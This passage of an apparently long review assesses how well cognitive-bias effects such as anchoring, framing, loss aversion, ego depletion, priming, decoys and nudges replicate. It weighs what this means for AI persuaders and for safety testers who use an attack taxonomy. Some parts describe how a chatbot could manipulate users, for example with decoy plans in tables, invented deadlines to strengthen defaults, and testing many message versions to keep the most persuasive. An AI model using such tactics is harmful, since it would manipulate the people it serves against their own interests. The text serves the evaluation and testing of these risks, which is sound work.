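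Even the reliable kind of anchoring is reliable only at the group level. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates to test whether researchers can measure how prone a given person is to anchoring. Most of the measures in this literature do not rank people in much the same order each time, as a reliable measure would. Canham's proposed demonstration, in which an AI system would assess a target's vulnerabilities before choosing an exploit, needs this kind of measurement. An AI persuader could still use anchors on everyone, but a score from one of these tests would be a poor guide to which people to use them on.

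### Framing

The first Many Labs project also repeated the disease problem, in which 600 lives are at stake. Klein and colleagues set the outbreak in each participant's own country and dropped the original's description of the disease as Asian, but otherwise left the choice unchanged. The effect was significant in 31 of the 36 samples and never significantly reversed. Overall, d was 0.60, about half the original's 1.13. The gap between the two wording groups was a little under 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981.

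The result hardly varied between samples beyond what chance would produce. It made no clear difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they lived in the United States. This is encouraging for applying the finding to new people, but all 36 samples read essentially the same story about 600 lives. Monin and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, praised the project but urged researchers to use several versions of a problem, because an effect that recurs with one text may be larger, smaller or absent with another. This limitation matters for AI persuaders because they would write their own text, which would rarely be about an epidemic.

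Another wording effect came out even stronger. In a 1941 survey, 62 percent of Americans said that the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said that it should forbid them. Refusing to allow something amounts to forbidding it, so the two figures should match, but "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow." The Many Labs version had a d of 1.96, compared with 0.65 in the original, and 35 of the 36 samples showed a significant effect. This would also count as framing in many catalogs, although it involves no gamble and prospect theory doesn't explain it.

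The largest direct test of prospect theory, the theory behind the disease problem, came in 2020. A team led by Kai Ruggeri gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article on the theory, changing little except the currencies and sums. The team was looking for the pattern the theory predicts, that people generally avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely. In one pair of questions from 1979, 80 percent of respondents preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000, but 92 percent preferred to gamble when the same amounts were losses.

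Ruggeri's team found the original pattern for 94 percent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons that the theory depends on, though the effects were often somewhat weaker than in 1979. Because every participant answered every question, the researchers could also see that individuals' answers did not always fit the theory, even where the group's did. Results also varied by country. Still, this is about as good a result as anyone can expect for a psychological theory retested after more than four decades and in 13 languages.

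The 1979 questions offered gambles involving only gains or only losses, so the answers do not settle whether losses weigh more than equal gains. Measuring this effect, called loss aversion, requires bets that mix gains and losses, and experiments with those bets have led to more disagreement.

### Loss aversion

In 2018 the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence did not support loss aversion as a general principle. They accepted that losses sometimes have more effect than gains, but thought gains have as much effect or more at other times. Their main objection was that the standard experiments confuse loss aversion with a tendency not to act. In a typical study of the endowment effect, some people receive a mug and say what they would sell it for, while others say what they would pay for one. Sellers ask for more than buyers offer, and the usual explanation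 is that giving up the mug feels like a loss. But keeping the mug also requires no action. If people need a reason to act, sellers will hold on to their mugs and buyers will hold on to their money, even if both weigh losses and gains equally.

The same problem affects many experiments with bets. Someone who turns down an even chance to win or lose $10 avoids a possible loss, but also sticks with what they have. Gal and Rucker pointed to small-stakes studies in which the reluctance to bet shrank or vanished once both options required an active choice.

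Several researchers replied in the same journal. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz agreed that loss aversion depends on circumstances, but didn't think this was a reason to discard it, since few effects in psychology hold everywhere. In 2020 Kellen Mrkva and colleagues answered with new data from five samples totaling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge and experience of the thing at stake were less loss averse, but on average people were loss averse at every level of knowledge and experience. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy, for example, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about features they knew less about.

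Two later meta-analyses estimated the loss weight λ, which is 1 if losses and gains count equally. The 1992 study of 25 students had put it at 2.25. Alexander Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues found 1.31, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.53. Ignoring the curvature of the value function, a λ of 1.96 implies that people would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $196, while a λ of 1.31 lowers that amount to $131.

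The intervals don't overlap, mostly because the two teams averaged different things. Brown's team used published estimates from laboratory and field studies, which defined and measured λ in many different ways. Walasek's team used the raw data from a much smaller set of experiments, all involving bets that mixed gains and losses, and fitted the same model to each. Published values of λ also depend on assumptions about the rest of the theory. For instance, forcing the curves for gains and losses to have the same shape can change the estimated loss weight.

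The choice of bets may also affect whether experiments find loss aversion. Experimenters often use gains up to twice as large as the losses, because they expect people to refuse less generous bets. In 2015 Walasek and Neil Stewart found the usual loss aversion with bets of this kind, none when gains and losses covered the same range, and the reverse when losses covered the larger range. They suggested that people judge an amount by where it ranks among the others they have seen, so losing $15 seems severe if no loss exceeds $20. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had seen different sets of bets, which could distort the comparison, and that responses to the bets that all the groups saw gave no good evidence that loss aversion disappeared. If Walasek and Stewart are right, an AI persuader could change how large a given loss seems by choosing which prices to show.

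Both averages are above 1, so people in these experiments do tend to give losses more weight when they choose. Gal and Rucker's objection applies more to the explanation for this, which determines what a persuader should do. If losses hurt more than gains please, telling people that they are about to lose $100 should work better than telling them that they could gain $100. If people mostly prefer to leave things alone, that wording may add little, and a persuader would do better to make the desired outcome the default. Neither a persuader nor a tester can work out which approach to try from a catalog entry that states only that losses loom larger than gains.

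### Entries in worse condition

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. In the most famous experiment, published in 1998, people who had resisted chocolates and eaten radishes gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. If the idea is right, a manipulator could wear a target down with tiresome questions before making the real request. A 2010 meta-analysis led by Martin Hagger covered 198 tests and found an average effect size of d = 0.62.

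In 2016 Hagger led a replication of the ego depletion effect in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. People worked on a computer task involving the letter "e" under either easy or demanding rules, then did a second task that required self-control. The effect size (d) was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Defenders of ego depletion objected that the first task might not have tired anyone. So in 2021 Kathleen Vohs, who had published many studies supporting the effect, led another test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, using procedures chosen with more attention to the theory. The effect size was 0.06, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the predicted effect existed.

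The contrast with the 2010 figure shows that a large literature can be weak evidence for an effect. Publication bias, combined with researchers choosing among several ways of analyzing their data, could have produced an average of 0.62 even if the true effect was small or zero.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy lists decision fatigue, a relative of ego depletion in which people's decisions get worse after they have made many. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65 percent of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and their chances recovered after the judges took a break to eat. But the cases didn't come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often anyway, tended to appear just before the breaks. Andreas Glöckner showed that part of the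 pattern could also arise if judges avoid starting long cases shortly before a break, because favorable rulings take longer. The study is therefore weak evidence of fatigue, although its flaws don't show that tired people decide as well as rested ones.

Behavioral priming has an even poorer record. The claim is that a passing reminder of money or old age, for example, can change what people later think or do without their realizing it. This differs from the well-established finding that reading "doctor" helps people recognize the word "nurse" a moment later. Klein and colleagues tested two priming effects. In the first test, participants guessed what time of day four photographs were taken, and half the participants saw an American flag in two of the photographs. The original study had found that the flag made people's political views more conservative. The second test used a faint image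 of $100 bills behind a questionnaire, which the original study had reported increased support for the existing social system.

| Prime | Original d | 95% interval in the original | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| American flag (US samples only) | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Faint image of money | 0.80 | 0.05 to 1.54 | −0.02 |

The original confidence intervals barely excluded zero, as one would expect if journals had selected small studies for their positive results. Klein and colleagues also separately analyzed people who had done the priming tasks first, in case the other experiments had interfered, and again found no effect.

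A wider count of social priming studies covers 70 replications. Twelve of the 18 that included at least one of the original authors found a significant effect, with an average d of 0.40 across the 18. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average d was 0.002. The original authors might be better at running these experiments, or their expectations might have affected the results. Which explanation is right matters little for AI persuasion, because a chatbot could not pick up from a list techniques that independent psychologists failed to reproduce in 52 attempts.

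The decoy effect, in which an inferior third option makes a similar one more attractive, is harder to grade because it recurs under some conditions. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated it in 1982. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported dozens of attempts to produce it. The effect appeared when they described options with numbers, such as a quality rating next to a price. It usually disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly, for example by tasting drinks, and in some cases the decoy made the similar option less popular.

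Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect is known to require that people notice the decoy is worse and have no strong prior preference between the other two options. Either requirement can fail when the options are pictures or tastes. This is a fair defense, but it makes the effect less important in practice than catalogs suggest, because shoppers often do have preferences and often can't tell at a glance that one product is better than another in every way that matters.

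Chatbots may be one of the places where decoys still work. A chatbot asked to compare phone plans will often answer with a table of prices and gigabytes, which resembles the conditions under which Frederick's team found the effect. The chatbot can also point out that one plan beats another, so the user doesn't have to notice. It would take an experiment with real users to find out whether this works, but a decoy in a table of numbers is more worth testing than a decoy among photographs of hotel rooms.

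### How the entries compare with the rest of the field

These are the most famous effects, and most catalog entries have had much less scrutiny. Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong has tried to replicate many classic findings about judgment and decision-making in preregistered studies. In *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, Feldman (2019) counted 23 of 39 replications as successful (59 percent), 3 as partly successful, 6 as inconclusive and 7 as likely unsuccessful (18 percent).

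Replication rates for social science in general are lower. The SCORE program, funded by the American defense research agency DARPA, sampled claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from psychology and economics to criminology. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in *Nature*. Researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded for 49 percent. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, equivalent to a drop in d from about 0.52 to 0.20. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent.

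Other projects have had similar replication rates. Many Labs 2 found significant effects in the original direction for 15 of 28 findings, or 54 percent. A project that repeated experiments first run on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, also replicated 54 percent of them, and effects averaged 45 percent of their original size.

Replication Index describes two situations that would each produce a replication rate near one half, so the rate alone doesn't show that half the findings are false. Suppose researchers repeat 100 experiments. If all 100 effects are real but so small that each replication has only an even chance of detecting its effect, about 50 will succeed. About 50 will also succeed if 50 effects are real and easy to detect and the other 50 don't exist. For someone checking an AI system, the first case would mean a long list of weak methods, and the second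 would mean a shorter list of strong ones mixed with useless entries.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026), a September 2026 reanalysis of the SCORE data, found that with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information to settle whether an effect exists. This supports some caution about verdicts on individual replications. Methods that combined the two studies while correcting for bias in the original rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of pairs, depending on the method. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals, so the effects were still a good deal smaller than the published ones.

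The replication rate to expect for a catalog entry depends on how the entry got there. Feldman's group chose classics, which had already survived decades of teaching and reuse. An entry that rests on one or two papers from 2012 more closely resembles the SCORE sample, so its chance of replicating is closer to 50%. Many such entries have never been retested. FORRT's page for the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* lists 17 studies, some of them replications themselves, and records a later replication for only five. One succeeded, two had mixed results and two failed.

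Compilers of catalogs can use forecasts to judge which untested entries are more doubtful than others. In SCORE, groups of people who forecast whether findings would replicate were right about three quarters of the time. An expert panel could review a catalog the same way and mark the entries that look doubtful, which would be much cheaper than running hundreds of experiments.

### Grading the entries

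The grades below reflect how well each effect has held up in large or independent tests, not how often attackers use it. The grades for sunk costs (continuing with something because of what one has already spent) and the gambler's fallacy come from the first Many Labs project, which replicated both effects. In the sunk-cost task, people imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and were slightly more willing to go if they had paid for it. In the gambler's fallacy task, people who saw a man roll three sixes guessed that he had been rolling for longer than people who saw two sixes and a three.

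| Entry | Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number people consider | 36 samples; 2,601 effect sizes | d from 1.17 to 2.42; average about 0.83 | Strong |
| Framing as gains or losses | 36 samples | d = 0.60 | Strong, mainly for one story |
| Gambler's fallacy | 36 samples | d = 0.61 | Strong, for one task |
| Sunk costs | 36 samples | d = 0.27 | Good, but small |
| Loss aversion | Two meta-analyses | λ of 1.31 or 1.96 | Good on average; size and cause disputed |
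| Decoy effect | Dozens of experiments | Appears with numbers, rarely with pictures | Mixed |
| Decision fatigue | Court records | Order of cases may explain it | Weak |
| Ego depletion | 23 and 36 laboratories | d = 0.04 and 0.06 | Poor |
| Anchoring on a background number | Many Labs 2; three further studies | d = 0.04 in Many Labs 2 | Poor |
| Subliminal anchoring | Two large replications | No sign of an effect | Poor |
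| Flag and money priming | 36 samples | d = 0.03 and −0.02 | Poor |

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's grades run from "theoretical" to "well-established", with none for an effect that researchers once accepted and then failed to reproduce. Adding one would be a simple improvement. The names of effects can also mislead readers about what has been replicated. Many Labs replicated the "norm of reciprocity," which may seem to support the taxonomy's example about returning favors. But that experiment asked Americans whether North Korean reporters should be free to work in the United States, either before or after asking whether American reporters should be free to work in North Korea. It tested consistency between the two answers and didn't involve favors.

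### What failure means for a persuader

A failed replication with a large sample puts an upper limit on a procedure's likely average effect. For background numbers, the top of the confidence interval was a d of 0.09. If the true effect were that large, a person who saw the high number would give a higher estimate than a person who saw the low number about 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The results for flag and money priming varied no more between the Many Labs samples than chance would predict, so no sample stood out as a population on which the priming worked. Those data can't rule out rare individuals who respond strongly, but a persuader would need some way to find them.

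A failed replication is much weaker evidence against other procedures that share a name or a goal with the one tested. Suppose a subscription service makes customers click through 12 screens to cancel, and many give up. Someone might list this as an attack that uses ego depletion. The replications give good reason to doubt that explanation, but the customers still gave up, perhaps because the remaining screens seemed like more trouble than another month's fee. Testers should still consider the 12 screens even if a catalog drops ego depletion. The catalog could list the screens as an exploit supported by direct evidence and leave the psychological explanation open.

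Anchoring replicates very well when an experimenter offers a number to people who have little idea of the answer and nothing to lose by being wrong. A buyer who hears a salesman's high price is suspicious of him, has a budget and can walk away. The replications make it reasonable to expect that anchors will sometimes work on such a buyer, but the d of 2.42 comes from questions about births per day and is not a reliable estimate of an anchor's effect on the price of a car.

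## How large the effects are and how much they vary

An effect can replicate every time and still be too small to use, or vary so much that a persuader can't predict whether it will work, do nothing or backfire on new people. The second premise is that catalog effects are large enough to use, and most of the evidence on this from outside the laboratory comes from research on nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice while leaving every option open and barely changing their economic incentives. Examples include a reminder, a different default or a statement that most people pay their tax on time. Many nudges use biases from the catalogs to influence real decisions. Their designers mostly wanted people to save more or eat better, but a persuader with worse motives could use the same methods.

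### The dispute over the average

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. At that size, a randomly chosen person who was nudged has about a 62 percent chance of showing more of the intended behavior than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. The paper also reported moderate publication bias, and the 0.43 average is not corrected for it.

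The same journal soon published two letters that did. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used a method that looks for two traces of missing studies. One is a shortage of results that fall short of statistical significance. The other is a tendency for small studies to report larger effects than big ones. The method fits many models of these patterns and averages their answers, giving more weight to the models that predict the data better. The overall average fell from 0.43 to 0.04:

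| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (what people are told) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure (how options are arranged, including defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

The letter's title is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, an average effect of zero fitted the data about as well as a nonzero average, so the data did not settle the question. They clearly favored an average of zero only for information and assistance. Some nudges could work even if the average is zero, and Maier and colleagues found signs of real variation in all three categories.

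The other letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues), applied three different corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. It put more emphasis on how much the effects vary. A later review, *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), estimates that 95 percent of nudge effects should fall between −0.92 and 1.08, so a persuader who knew only this range would have little idea what a new nudge would do.

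Choosing among several analyses can also inflate average effects, and registering the analysis plan in advance makes this harder to do. The same review reports that preregistered nudge studies average 0.23, about half of the 2022 figure, without correcting for missing studies.

### Texts about bedtime and plates of pasta

The psychologists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, thought that both the original average and the corrected ones were meaningless. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories, reminders and food.

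The largest reminder effect came from an experiment with 46 high school students, some of whom received texts about going to bed on time. The texts had no significant effect on sleep across the whole sample, but among the 20 white students, those who got the texts slept longer (d = 1.18). The meta-analysis included only the result for white students. The largest food effect (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria study in which customers who were served 50 percent more pasta for the same price ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told Simmons and colleagues that it involved no nudge.

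The lowest food effect, −0.24, came from an experiment in which people chose fewer vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them in a separate section. The meta-analysis counted this as a nudge that backfired, although the researchers had expected this result. It would be a success for a restaurant trying to sell more steak. Whether an effect is positive or negative often depends on the goal, so a persuader could use some of the results that pull an average toward zero.

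Maier's group replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They agreed that the nudges were very different and said that, with hindsight, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. But they defended averaging as a guard against being fooled by a single study. With only 20 students, the estimate of 1.18 for the sleep texts has a standard error of about 0.5, meaning that chance alone could easily move it by that much. Reminders in general had a corrected average of 0.005 and a spread of 0.117. The best guess for the texts is a weighted mix of the two, in which the study's own result gets this weight:

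weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

Here the weight is about 5 percent, so the estimate shrinks from 1.18 to about 0.07. Shrinking estimates this way protects well against overrating an impressive result in a catalog, but it depends on choosing a sensible group of studies to shrink toward, and Data Colada had questioned that choice.

The rejoinder also estimated that nudge effects have a standard deviation of 0.32 after correction. By this estimate, 21.5 percent of the nudges in academic studies have effects above 0.3. That is a small minority for a government choosing one nudge, but enough to be useful to someone who can try them all.

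In September 2026 Ulrich Schimmack reanalyzed the data again in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* He pointed out that 91 percent of the published estimates were positive, whereas the corrected models imply nearly as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. The models attribute the difference to many negative effects that researchers found but didn't publish. That may be right, but the data would look much the same if few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a minority work well. The models rule this out because they assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve.

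Schimmack then calculated the average true effect among nudges that work in the intended direction. It was 0.26 in the model from Maier's group and 0.44 in the one from the other letter. These averages are less encouraging than they seem because the positive half of any bell curve centered on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so they largely reflect how much the effects vary. Also, nobody choosing a nudge knows beforehand whether it will work in the intended direction.

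His other analysis doesn't assume a bell curve and uses only the positive results. It estimates their average effect at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, and predicts that 72 percent of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat. It also can't rule out that many weak results are missing. Schimmack makes a good case that some nudges have sizable effects, but that doesn't make 0.43 a good forecast of the next nudge's effect.

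### Trials with nothing left out

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by collecting every trial run by two of the largest American Nudge Units, teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. The baselines of the two samples differed somewhat. In the government trials, the share rose from about 17.5 to 18.9 percent, a d of roughly 0.05. This is close to the corrected average of 0.04, which came from different data and a different method.

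DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples in the academic studies. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. They left out changes of default, as the 2020 version of their paper explains, so the 1.4 points don't show how well defaults work.

The academic average falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points when one flawed paper is removed. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, found that this paper, a study of bananas in a Swedish supermarket, supplied the three largest effects in the sample. The study reported that telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands raised the organic bananas' share of sales from 25 to 76 percent, but it compared sales with the previous week's instead of with those of a randomly chosen control group. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the 37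 largest effects and found that the invalid ones were concentrated among the very largest. A persuader who picked the most impressive published result would therefore have a good chance of picking an invalid one.

Whether 1.4 points is large enough to use depends on the size of the audience. A company that sends a message to a million customers would gain about 14,000 sales. Someone trying to persuade one person would have little reason to bother, because on average the nudge changes one choice in about 70.

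People who run nudge trials can predict the average effect better than they can predict which nudge will work. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to forecast the results of the government trials. Most guessed too high, but practitioners' forecasts of the average were almost exactly right. Szaszi and colleagues concluded in a 2025 review that even experts who know the setting, the people and the details of a nudge struggle to predict its effect.

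### When the correction decides the answer

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation in studies of environmental behavior. It reanalyzed 144 effects from 91 field studies that tried to change habits such as energy use or recycling without paying people. Only 11 came from nudges by the paper's narrow definition; the rest came from information, appeals, comparisons with neighbors and similar methods. The average effect was 0.093 in the intended direction before correction and zero after it. The data were about 64 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. The spread between studies was 0.04. The result for the 11 nudges was inconclusive.

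Nearly all of this correction comes from treating the larger effects in small studies as a sign of bias. The effect averaged 0.335 in studies with fewer than 100 people per condition and 0.028 in those with more than 500. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that penalize small studies and corrected only for missing nonsignificant results, the data no longer favored either answer.

The choice of statistical correction also changes the estimated effect of nudges in general. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect size was 0.27 before correction, 0.29 after one kind of correction, and 0.004 after a correction for small-study effects.

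Small studies might report larger effects because journals rejected the ones that found little or no effect. They might also deliver a stronger treatment. Researchers studying 50 households can visit each one and answer questions, while researchers studying 50,000 usually send a letter. If treatment strength explains the difference, near-zero averages are weaker evidence that AI persuasion is harmless, because a chatbot can hold a long individual conversation with each of 50,000 people. The meta-analyses don't separate the two explanations, so we can't tell from them how reassuring the near-zero averages are.

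Looking at a narrower category doesn't always give a clearer answer. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of a single technique, telling people about others' health behavior. The average effect was small and disappeared after correction, and results still varied a good deal from study to study.

### Defaults

Defaults are the main exception to the pattern of small average effects. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average d of 0.68, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.83. If the two rates are equally far from 50 percent, about 63 percent of people choose an option when it is the default and about 37 percent choose it when the alternative is the default.

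Critics of nudging mostly accept that defaults work. Szaszi and colleagues made an exception for defaults in the warning they gave in their 2022 letter. Simmons and colleagues suggested that publication bias might run the other way for defaults, since researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone expects. The corrected average for all structural nudges, which include defaults, was only 0.12, which is some reason for caution. But that category also contains many other interventions, and the interval around its average reaches 0.43.

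The effects of defaults also vary widely around their average. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) note that 98 percent of the variation between the 58 studies went beyond what sampling error would produce. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the spread, but the interval around the average allows a rough estimate. If the studies had about equal weight, the standard deviation between them would be close to 0.6, nearly as large as the average. According to the 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues, about ten of the studies (17 percent) found no effect and about two (3.5 percent) found a negative one. The review also describes an experiment that tested one default on 11 groups of participants. The default had a significant effect in ten of them, but the size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

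In one of the failures, 63 percent of people who had to make their own colonoscopy appointment attended, and attendance was 22 percent lower among people who were sent a date and time by post. Defaults have the strongest effect when people don't have to do anything more, as with automatic pension enrollment, but people with a colonoscopy appointment still have to go to it.

Other defaults have little effect. In a study that Simonsohn and colleagues describe, economists registering for a conference could pay a fee to offset the carbon emissions from their travel. When they had to opt in, 39 percent paid, compared with 44 percent when they had to opt out. The same comparison in the online organ donation experiment showed a gap of 40 percentage points. Economists may have firmer views about fees than most people have about donor registration in an imaginary state, though the two studies differ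 in too many ways to be sure.

In four experiments, one of them preregistered and nationally representative, White and colleagues found that defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people had longer, making the desired action the default gave little or no advantage. People talking to a chatbot can usually take as long as they like, so a default in a conversation may be weaker than one on a form filled in on a busy first day at work. A chatbot could reduce this difference by inventing a deadline.

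A persuader who takes one method from a catalog and uses it once, without testing it, should therefore expect a modest benefit from most of these methods. The benefit from a default should be larger, provided that the persuader gets the desired result when people do nothing. When defaults work also depends on why people follow them.

### An illustration: the best of 20 versions

A persuader who can try many versions and keep the best one can expect a different result. The numbers that follow illustrate this and don't come from any real persuader.

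Suppose that someone writes 20 versions of a message. The versions' true effects come from a bell curve with an average of 0.04, the corrected average for nudges, and a standard deviation of 0.30, slightly less than the corrected spread. A version picked at random has an expected effect of 0.04 and about a 45 percent chance of backfiring. But the largest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, so the best version has an expected effect of

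0.04 + 1.87 × 0.30 ≈ 0.60

The persuader can't observe true effects and has to test the versions. If each test compares about 22 people who see the message with 22 who don't, the measured effect has a standard error of about 0.30. The measured effects then vary both because the versions differ and because of chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.30²), or about 0.42. The version that looks best will have an average measured effect of

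0.04 + 1.87 × 0.42 ≈ 0.83

Some of that is luck. The spread and the standard error are equal, so the weight in the shrinkage formula is one half, and the expected true effect of the apparent winner is

0.04 + ½ × (0.83 − 0.04) ≈ 0.44

The persuader would overestimate the effect of the message it found by nearly a factor of two, but that message would still be 11 times as effective as the average one. The search would take about 900 people. A company with a popular chatbot could recruit that many in minutes, and some AI systems can learn what works without anyone designing the test.

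The outcome depends heavily on the spread. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, pooled 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision skills. After correction, they found an average of 0.063 and a spread of 0.129. The same calculation with their figures, and with those from the climate study, gives smaller gains:

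| Average and spread used | Truly best of 20 | Apparent best, 22 people per group | Apparent best, 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.30 (nudges) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0.063 and 0.129 (behavior change) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0.04 (climate) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even small, noisy tests are useful with the first set of figures, but testing 20 versions gains a persuader little with the climate figures, because there are no strong versions. The two averages are nearly the same, so neither a persuader nor someone trying to guard against one can tell from the average alone which situation applies.

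The assumption that effects follow a bell curve also matters. Suppose instead that one version in 20 has an effect of 0.8 and the others have none. The average is again 0.04, but a persuader with 20 versions has about a 64 percent chance of having at least one that works well. This resembles Schimmack's alternative account of the nudge data, in which most nudges do little and a few work well.

### How much of the spread a persuader could use

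Some of the measured spread comes from publication bias and quirks of measurement, so a persuader couldn't exploit it. Selective publication changes the estimated spread as well as the average. Correcting for it reduced the spread from 0.375 to 0.32 in the rejoinder by Bayesian Spectacles, and Szaszi and colleagues suggested in their 2022 letter that much of the variability between nudge studies might come from differences in how severe the publication bias was. Measurement can also inflate individual effects. The pasta study reached a d of 3.08 because many customers finished their plates, so the amounts recorded for them were identical and the standard deviation was very small. For calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80, according to Replication Index.

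A more serious objection is that the studies differ in their settings, goals and participants, which a persuader often can't choose. Someone selling one insurance policy through a chatbot can rewrite the pitch, but can't switch to influencing what people eat. If most of the spread arises because some behaviors are easier to change than others, rewriting the message 20 times will help much less than the illustration suggests. The figures from Kaiser and colleagues have a different limitation because most of their inputs are averages over many studies, which would hide variation between individual versions.

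In one project described in a 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues, several research teams each designed their own experiment to test the same five hypotheses. For several hypotheses, the teams' results pointed in opposite directions. Another project used 45 designs to study whether competition affects moral behavior, and differences in design made the results vary about 1.6 times as much as the typical standard error. Neither project studied persuasion, but both suggest that details of wording and procedure can greatly affect results even when the question stays the same.

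The review lists eight features that could change how well a default works, including how much people care about the topic and whether they think someone is recommending the option. These details are hard to work out in advance because eight features can combine in 247 ways, and a ninth would raise this to 502. A psychologist who wants a theory of defaults has to make sense of those combinations, but a persuader can just test versions and see which one works. That version may stop working when the audience or the offer changes.

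Most nudge studies also tested ways to get people to do things they already somewhat wanted to do, such as eat better or save for retirement. Conti and colleagues cite research in which nudges had more effect when they favored an option people already wanted. A manipulator often wants people to act against their own aims, so even a well-tested nudge may have less effect when used for manipulation.

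These findings should change how safety testers use a catalog. A tester who tries one gain-or-loss wording in a chatbot and finds no effect has learned something about that wording but much less about framing in general. Testing 20 wordings on the same decision would show how much their effects vary. The tester could then retest the wording that seemed strongest on new people, since its first result will probably be too high.

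## Whether a bias is a weakness or a reasonable inference

A message can change what people choose without exploiting any flaw in their reasoning, as when a forecast of rain leads someone to take an umbrella. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have disputed the third premise, which is that the effects in the catalogs are weaknesses and that people who show them are reasoning badly. The dispute affects how to protect people from AI persuaders, because training someone out of a sensible habit would leave them worse off whenever nobody is trying to manipulate them.

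### The dispute over Linda

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the errors in Tversky and Kahneman's research don't violate probability theory. Much of the later argument concerned an imaginary woman called Linda, who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. When people are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, about 85 percent choose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more likely, a principle known as the conjunction rule.

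Gigerenzer (1996) objected in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that the rule was too narrow a standard. Some statisticians hold that probabilities apply only to repeatable events, and Linda is a single case. People also have to interpret the question. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. Between 20 and 50 percent of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and on that reading the popular answer does not break the rule.

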